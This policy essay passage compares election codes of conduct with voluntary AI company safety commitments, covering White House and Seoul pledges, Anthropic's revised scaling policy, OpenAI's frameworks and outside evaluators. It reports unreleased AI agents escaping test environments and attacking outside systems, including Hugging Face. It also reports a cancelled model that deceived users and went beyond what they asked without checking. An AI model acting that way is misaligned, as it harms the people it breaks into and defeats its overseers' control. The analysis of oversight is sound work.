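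The design is weakest when the accused is the prime minister. In April 2022 police fined Johnson for attending a gathering that broke pandemic rules, and the following month he declared he had not breached the Ministerial Code. His next adviser, Christopher Geidt, resigned in June. Since November 2024 the adviser has been able to open an investigation without the prime minister's permission, but that year's new edition of the code left the final decision with the prime minister.

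Separate guidance from the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, restrains the government before a general election. In 2024 it applied from 25 May until the vote on 4 July. Ministers kept their powers but were asked to postpone decisions that a new government might want to make differently, unless delay would harm the national interest or waste money. The guidance also restricted publicity, and civil servants were told to avoid anything that could cast doubt on their impartiality.

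In Britain, civil servants do most of the enforcing, before a decision takes effect. The senior official in each department answers personally to Parliament for its spending. If a minister insists on spending that the official considers improper or poor value, the official can demand a written order, which the department normally publishes. The minister can still go ahead, but must publicly take responsibility during a campaign. Indian officials can refer a proposal to the Commission, while British officials have no outside body that can forbid it. However, British officials are better protected from retaliation, because ministers have little power to move them to a worse post for objecting.

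Nobody seems to have measured how many announcements British ministers hold back. Restraint before an election does not always hurt the government, though, because the guidance can give it an excuse to postpone something unpopular. In April 2017, for example, ministers were under a court order to publish a draft plan on air pollution. Three days before the deadline, they cited the pre-election rules and asked to wait until after the June election. The High Court refused because a convention could not override a legal duty, and the government published the draft on 5 May.

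### The cases side by side

The table compares the four countries on the five conditions that mattered in India. Britain has two rows because its two sets of rules work so differently.

| Code | Escalation | Control over officials | Publicity | Timing | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, Electoral Code | From a warning to deregistration, but light penalties in the cases above | Over election staff, not over government spending | Reasoned public judgments | Fixed period; contested speech cases ended after the vote | Strong: judges decide |
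| Nigeria, peace accords | None | None | Televised signing, public appeals | Signed weeks or days before the vote; no rulings | Respected committee without powers |
| Ghana, party codes | Private rebuke, then public naming; a criminal law on militias since 2019 | None | Depends on rivals and the monitoring bodies | 2012 code ready a year ahead; monthly reviews | Mixed: parties sit in judgment with outsiders |
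| Britain, Ministerial Code | From an apology to dismissal, if the prime minister agrees | Little | High once the findings are out | Always in force; two days to over eight months | Weak: the prime minister decides |
| Britain, pre-election guidance | No set penalty | Strong: officials can object beforehand | A published order if the minister insists | Short, known period | Civil servants who outlast the minister |

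These cases can disprove some simple claims. South Africa shows that legal force and an independent court do not guarantee a ruling before the vote. Rayner's resignation shows that a code without legal force can force a very senior minister out of office within days. The Patel case shows that the same code can fail when the prime minister disagrees with the adviser. Jonathan's concession shows that a president can give up power peacefully after signing a pledge that carried no penalty, but it does not show that the pledge was the reason.

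These cases can't show how much each condition contributes. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and the table has only five rows. The countries also differ in wealth, history of political violence and how close their elections are. Their codes have different aims, and a rule meant to prevent riots needs a different measure of success from one meant to delay a spending announcement. The four countries were also chosen because their codes differ, so they may not be typical.

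Comparisons within one country would make better tests, because most other things stay the same. Researchers could compare how often British ministers faced an inquiry before and after November 2024, when the adviser gained the power to start one without permission. In South Africa, they could compare politicians who faced similar complaints in the same campaign, and see whether those who went before a judge early behaved differently in the remaining weeks from those whose hearings came late.

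## What AI companies promised and what they did

In July 2023, seven AI companies made public promises about safety to the White House. No law required the promises, and nobody could punish a company for breaking them. Kerala's political parties had likewise agreed on rules in 1960 before anyone could enforce them. The AI companies' promises, and later ones that built on them, became harder to keep once keeping them risked delaying products or giving rivals a lead.

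### Who promised what

The companies that signed in July 2023 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They made eight commitments:

- to "red-team" their models, which means having people inside and outside the company try to make a model do harm
- to share information about risks with governments and other companies
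- to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because a thief who copies them can run the model
- to reward outsiders who report flaws
- to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- to report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and how the company tested them
- to research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- to build AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

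The White House said the companies would start at once, but it set no deadlines and appointed nobody to check compliance. The first version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that trailed the leaders could release a new model that the commitments didn't cover. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the same company's best existing one. The commitments last until regulations cover "substantially the same issues", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). California and the European Union now have laws on frontier AI, but nobody is responsible for deciding whether those laws have ended the commitments.

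The promises made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were more demanding. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Samsung, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also require each company to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain how it will stay below them. "In the extreme", it must not develop or deploy a model at all. A company may change its approach if it publicly explains why.

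Some companies already had safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability before deploying it. For a model at the "Critical" level, the company must have safeguards even during development. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice.

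| Promise | Deadline | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, from July 2023 | None | Nobody | Nothing specified |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Framework due by February 2025 | Each company, with outside input "as appropriate" | Nothing specified |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 version | Before deployment, or during development at the Critical level | Company leaders, overseen by a board committee | No outside penalty |
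| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 version | Risk reports every three to six months | Chief executive and a designated officer, with outside review in some cases | Internal investigation and "corrective action" |

The frameworks resemble Britain's Ministerial Code, under which prime ministers judge their own ministers. A company's leaders similarly decide whether their own product is safe enough to sell.

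### What companies could show for the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the most thorough check on those commitments, and came out two years after the first companies signed. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. They then looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

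The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple scored lowest, at 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and eleven of them scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two of the three indicators, and judging by the average, Amazon and Google met one each. Some of the zeros matter less because several signatories mainly build on other companies' models and have few weights of their own to steal. This does not apply to Meta, which also scored zero.

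The companies' highest average score, 92 per cent, was for helping people recognise AI-generated sound and images. That average is inflated because companies that made no models for generating sound or images got the points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84 per cent.

Early signatories scored higher than late ones (69 against 45 per cent on average), and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, scored higher than non-members (74 against 41 per cent). These findings are nearly the same, because all six forum members signed in July 2023 and only one other company, Inflection, signed then. Inflection scored 37 per cent, below the average for September signatories. Signing early therefore seems to indicate little more than that a company was a large AI developer with staff to write safety documents.

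A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company may have kept a promise without publicly showing it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company has a decent reason not to describe how it guards its model weights. The indicators also count equally, and seven concern public reporting while only three concern weights, so a company could leave its weights unprotected and still score 90 per cent.

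The scores also can't show what companies would have done without promising. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, for instance, but they would have advertised those anyway. Researchers could get a better idea by scoring what the same companies had published before July 2023, and by scoring similar companies that never signed. If signatories improved much more than the others, and mostly on indicators with no advertising value, the promises would probably explain some of the improvement.

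### Missed deadlines and late reports

At the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access by late April 2024.

The Seoul deadline had a better result. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published safety frameworks in the week or so before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. On 7 February, OpenAI (2025) published an update on its own progress. In March, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, listed twelve companies with frameworks, including ten of the original sixteen signatories. The other six were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. METR may have left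 out broader policies on responsible AI, so some of the six may have thought they had kept their promise.

Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft by the deadline and promised a final version within three months. It released the final version in August 2025, about three months late.

Several large companies rushed to finish their policies in the same week before the summit, and it is hard to think of another reason for this than their promise. The timing is some of the best evidence that a voluntary promise changed what companies did. But the promise only required them to write a policy, which is much easier than holding back a model.

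Companies were less punctual with safety reports on individual models. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and gave its experimental status as the reason for not publishing a safety report until about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate report, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a report on it in August.

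Google and OpenAI defended themselves by classifying the model so that the promise did not yet apply, or did not apply at all. Officials in Bihar did the same when they called a ten-day-old cash scheme an existing programme. The defence has some merit, since a full report on every minor update would waste time. But people can use and misuse an experimental model as soon as a company makes it available. The Seoul text requires companies to report on their models' capabilities and limitations but sets no deadline, so it is hard to call even a long delay a clear breach. Commercial pressure seems enough to explain the delays, because a company gains from releasing a model early and gains little from publishing the report on the same day.

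### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. If the company could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

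On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that promise. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter safeguards are mostly in the second group, and Anthropic no longer commits to following them on its own. The company also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress, but does not treat them as binding.

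Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It could not easily tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But longer laboratory trials had not shown that the risk was high, and newer models were out before the trials finished. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and some safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

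Its executives emphasized competition more when they spoke to the press. Semafor quotes one as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quotes, the company mentioned "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic already had strong competitors in 2023, so competition alone does not explain why it changed the policy when it did. The promise had also become more likely to constrain the company, because its models were getting closer to the higher levels. Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that the situation the company feared, in which one developer pauses while the others carry on, "has not yet arisen", so the promise to pause was never tested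 in the situation that mattered most.

The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. The company replies that it always called the policy a living document. It announced the change openly and gave reasons, as the Seoul commitments require. But companies also promised in those commitments not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. It is doubtful whether a company keeps that promise if it makes its strictest safeguards depend on its rivals, and nobody has the authority to decide.

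The earlier policy did have some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced the third of its safety levels, which included filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better filters than it otherwise would have, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its own. This is the company's own account, and fear of being linked to an attack might have led it to build the filters anyway. The account is still consistent with the rest of the story, because Anthropic kept the part of its promise that it says it could keep at a reasonable cost.

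An example with invented numbers shows why a promise to pause is so fragile. Suppose a company that pauses loses 20 if its rivals carry on and 5 if they pause too, while a company that openly breaks its promise loses 8 through reduced trust. The company then keeps its word only if its rivals also pause. If it can rewrite the policy beforehand and explain why, it may lose only 3. It would then not keep the promise even if everyone else did, unless its leaders cared enough about safety to accept the greater loss.

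Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments both depend partly on what their competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (Fortune, 2025). It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. These conditional promises are more honest than absolute ones the companies would not keep, but they also allow one careless developer to release the others from part of their obligations.

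The policy is also hard to track because it changes often. Anthropic issued four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, and five between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Its board has to approve the changes, and the company publishes each version with a record of them. Some of the changes may be trivial, but anyone trying to hold Anthropic to its commitments must first check which version applied at the time.

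### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met one of its own thresholds, for AI systems that greatly speed up AI research. Under version 3.4 of its policy, the threshold is met if either models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the company could "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

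Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9. A doubled year would bring a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. The baseline must be the fastest sustained progress the company saw before AI contributed much to the research.

Anthropic said it based its conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It could have waited to observe the doubling, but its policy did not allow it to ignore one it already expected.

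The consequences under Anthropic's current policy are mild. The 2023 approach would have required a company to stop if it reached a new level without the matching safeguards. Anthropic now plans to run ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all its critical development work, and publish the results. If it redacts a risk report so heavily that outsiders can't judge the report's conclusions, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version. It must delay development only if it has a clear lead, which is unlikely while OpenAI and Google have models of similar strength.

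Anthropic may have made the announcement mainly for reasons other than its public promise. The announcement appeared in an amended filing for the company's sale of shares to the public, and American law penalises companies that mislead investors in such filings. Five days earlier METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, had estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, so silence would have looked odd. The news may even have attracted investors, who tend to like rapid progress. The policy still had some effect, because without its published threshold Anthropic could have described its progress much more vaguely.

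### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best case for taking company standards seriously. That summer, during an internal cybersecurity test, one of its unreleased models reached outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August OpenAI determined that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during the development of a model at that level, whether or not the company planned to release it.

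OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold and added monitoring that used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models themselves. (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes this as a fifth of a computing cluster, which overstates it because OpenAI does not monitor everything its computers do.) These steps delayed research and cost a lot of money, so they go well beyond publishing a document.

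OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. It released the model that month with stronger safeguards. The framework permits this because it requires a company to reduce the risk at the Critical level but does not forbid a release.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version of GPT-6 Astra, was due in October for use in ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled it, and the company confirmed this the same day. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond what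 users had asked for without checking with them. The company had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved, whereas the thresholds in the company's published framework concern dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI had written in August that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour (that a model acts as its developers intend), under an approach that "extends beyond" the framework. If a promise explains the decision, it is this general one, made six weeks earlier, and outsiders could not see exactly what standard the model had to meet. In the month it cancelled Astra, OpenAI also released a model that had reached the framework's highest threshold.

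Other explanations are at least as plausible. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, particularly when customers let it work unsupervised. After the Hugging Face incident, another escape could have brought lawsuits and new regulation. TechSpot notes that OpenAI announced its slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down. The threat was probably not decisive, since Sanders sat with the minority, but it showed which way opinion was moving. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, joined other industry leaders that September in calling for slower development. A release that went wrong a month later would have been very embarrassing.

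Publicity is a weaker explanation for the cancellation itself, because OpenAI confirmed it only after the newspaper had reported it. A company that cancelled a model mainly to look responsible would probably have announced the decision first. But OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* the same day, which argues that developers should have to document the safety of a large training run before continuing it, so the company may have been preparing to announce the cancellation anyway.

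The sacrifice was also smaller than it first looked. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which was only weeks old, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Even so, a delay of a month or two hurts a company in a market where the leading competitors release new models every few weeks. Judging whether the standard or the circumstances mattered more would require results from the same deception tests for the cancelled model and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the score that OpenAI required before it knew either result. If GPT-6.2 Astra reached the score that the cancelled model had missed, OpenAI accepted a delay to keep its standard. If OpenAI lowered the required score in between, the September cancellation only postponed the release.

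## Which of these conditions hold for AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have worked under safety frameworks for only about three years, too short a time to show how companies behave under a code that nobody can enforce. The American chemical industry has a longer record. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. In October 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a code of conduct that all its members had to adopt.

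### Responsible Care

The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. For example, a company had to have a programme for reducing waste but could choose its own target. Members graded themselves every year. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but had never done so when *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the code worked.

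King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that American factories file with the Environmental Protection Agency. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

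Companies that were dirtier, larger or better known were more likely to join. Members then improved their scores more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each firm or facility only with itself over time, but that test depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Neither method showed any benefit from the code. Members may have looked worse partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in those years, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction without doing better than non-members.

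Later studies found a worse result for pollution and a better one for accidents. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Plants in their sample were cutting pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so the difference equalled nearly four years of cuts. But Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69 per cent reduction. A different statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents.

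The contrast may exist because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, AI companies should be better at preventing failures that embarrass them or upset customers than at reducing risks that fall mainly on other people.

In response to the criticism, the association had by 2002 replaced its old codes with what it called a modernised management system and required outside checks on security (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 every member needed outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared 821 plants before and after that change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant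 effect on accidents either. The certifiers may have checked only that a plant had the right procedures. Nearly 1,200 facilities now undergo such audits (American Chemistry Council, *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024*, 2024), but the council's report gives only members' own trends and does not compare them with other firms.

King and Lenox thought that self-regulation might need sanctions from "informed outsiders". They contrasted Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry's own inspection body, which had twice shown its findings to the government regulator. In one of those cases the regulator ordered a shutdown. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later listed outside pressure and impartial checks as separate requirements. The certification studies support separating them, because inspection without penalties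 seems to have changed little.

### Escalation

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models sold in the EU, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

Its first big test concerns AI agents that escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. The European Commission asked both companies for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

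The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies were testing their models when the agents escaped. Bloomberg's sources thought the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks, but lawyers quoted in October disputed this, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). If the lawyers are right, Europe's penalties do not apply during testing, when some of the most serious known incidents happened.

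California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company can break the law by breaking its own policy. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Both laws could still change, since President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws.

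A company with annual sales of 40 billion dollars could face a European fine of 1.2 billion dollars, while California's SB 53 caps the penalty at 1 million dollars per violation. SB 53 also lets companies weaken their frameworks, as Anthropic did in February 2026, provided that they publish the change and explain it.

AI regulators have no quick, moderate penalty like India's campaign ban, but a short release ban could serve as one. A company that missed a deadline for a safety report or broke its own framework would be barred from releasing a new model for 14 days, except to fix a security flaw. If a company sees a 2 per cent chance of the 1.2-billion-dollar fine, the fine's expected cost is 24 million dollars. A release ban that would cost the company 150 million dollars and had a 40 per cent chance of being imposed would have an expected cost of 60 million. The European Commission can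 already restrict sales, but companies would find the threat more credible if the Commission published in advance which breaches lead to a ban and for how long.

### Staff and suppliers

India's Commission can stop a payment because the officials who must process it answer partly to the Commission during an election. No outside body has similar authority over the engineers who train and release AI models.

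Those engineers do have power. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. But the staff used their power to restore the company's leader, and many held shares whose value depended on its success. Refusing to work on an unsafe model would mean opposing their employer and acting against their own financial interest.

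The law gives some protection to staff who report problems. SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic risk, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers only people whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so most other engineers have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. EU whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Staff can also face financial pressure. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements said departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. After Vox reported the clause, OpenAI dropped it and said it had never used it.

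Unlike whistleblowers, who can only raise an alarm, companies that supply computing power could stop a training run. They have little reason to do so at present because they own stakes in the developers they supply. Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. An American executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

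Under a rule modelled on India's screening committees, a cloud company could not provide computing power for a training run above a set size until a regulator confirmed that the developer had filed a safety assessment. The regulator would not need to notice a breach, because the run could not begin without the confirmation. Google and other developers that own their data centres would need a separate rule, since they would otherwise be checking themselves. A developer could also split a large run among several suppliers, so the regulator would have to add up the computing power they all provided.

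### Publicity

Companies now have to disclose more than they promised in 2023. SB 53 requires a company releasing a new frontier model to publish a report that includes summaries of its risk assessments. But companies write these reports themselves, and *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies do not yet make standard safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute.

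An outsider with access can sometimes check a company's wording. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which was the threshold in its own policy. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that the private version of Anthropic's report gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR read both versions and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

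METR published that review on 5 November alongside its own measurement. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On Anthropic's version of a common capability index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

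Readers could not check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could make AI development more dangerous. But the public then has to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. METR did at least negotiate the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them.

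Public criticism of the company soon became much harsher. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and cited the company's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. The Next Web reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

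The statement may hurt Anthropic more than it would hurt a rival, because some customers and employees choose the company for its reputation on safety. It also came as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Still, there is no sign yet that the statement has changed the company's behaviour. The criticism drew on a policy change that Anthropic itself had announced, so other companies might conclude that it is safer to promise and publish less.

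Required disclosure would reduce that problem if every company had to report the same few measurements on the same dates. Redactions could also expire after 12 months, when the company would have to publish the sensitive evidence it had removed unless the outside evaluator agreed that it was still dangerous. Commercial secrets lose value quickly because models are out of date within months, though instructions for a cyberattack might need to stay secret for longer.

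### Timing

The Model Code takes effect on a day that everyone knows. The release of an AI model looks like a natural equivalent, because it is public and the company wants attention for it. Release also gives an enforcer some leverage, since the company loses money each day it is delayed. SB 53 already makes release the deadline for the public report it requires.

But a model can do harm long before its release, as happened at Hugging Face. Staff may also use a new model for months before release to write code and run experiments, which is how AI speeds up AI research. Rules that begin at release would not cover any of this, just as the Model Code did not cover most of Bihar's payments to women. A company might also delay a release to avoid scrutiny while still using the model internally.

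Some existing rules start earlier, including parts of OpenAI's and Anthropic's own policies. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. But a company that releases a new model every few weeks can release several between summaries.

A better start date would be the beginning of a training run above a set size or the day a model became available to more than, say, 100 employees, whichever came first. The regulator could estimate the first date from the amount of hardware. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. A company planning such a run would therefore know in advance that the rules would apply. The size limit would need regular updates, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing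 power. The employee-access date would cover capable models that fell below the limit.

### Independence

AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. METR works with both companies.

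| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Each works within an agreed scope |
| Funding | No payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but free use of its models | Mixed: METR relies on donations, while Goodfire is a commercial company |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot block a report but can require redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

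The terms have improved quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older agreement that still let Anthropic veto publication, although the company made no redactions. METR has also been willing to criticise Anthropic, finding in May that the company's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion about the risks of automated research (METR, 2026).

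Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part fairly well. It reports raising commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The operational part is harder to meet because METR's team uses equipment and workspace that Anthropic provides, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

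Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, has a different conflict of interest. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, so a competitor partly owns one of OpenAI's assessors. That might make Goodfire harsher towards OpenAI, but it could also make OpenAI more reluctant to share its secrets.

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check because it has too few staff, it has close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR acknowledges the social ties. The argument about authority is the strongest. Anthropic could end METR's access after a damaging report, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor, and India's election commissioners at least have fixed terms. The bad publicity would hurt Anthropic, which gives METR some protection, but an evaluator that wants to keep its access still has a reason to be careful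 about what it reports.

A levy on AI companies could pay for evaluators who do not depend on the companies' goodwill. A levy of 0.1 per cent of sales would raise 40 million dollars a year from a company with sales of 40 billion. A public body would assign evaluators by lot from a list of qualified organisations for two-year terms, and the company could not dismiss them. The lottery would also make it hard for a company to claim that its evaluator was biased, just as Brazil's random audits made it hard for mayors to claim bias. The main obstacle is that very few organisations are qualified, so the lottery might have only four or five names in the first years.

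### Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact"

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek this "Manchester Compact". His office's outline covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

Disclosure would help with publicity, and outside checks would partly help with independence, depending on who chooses and pays the checkers. The outline does not specify penalties, control over suppliers or when a company's duties begin. That is normal for a proposal at this stage, and governments may add such details during negotiations. They may also remove some, since all members would have to agree.

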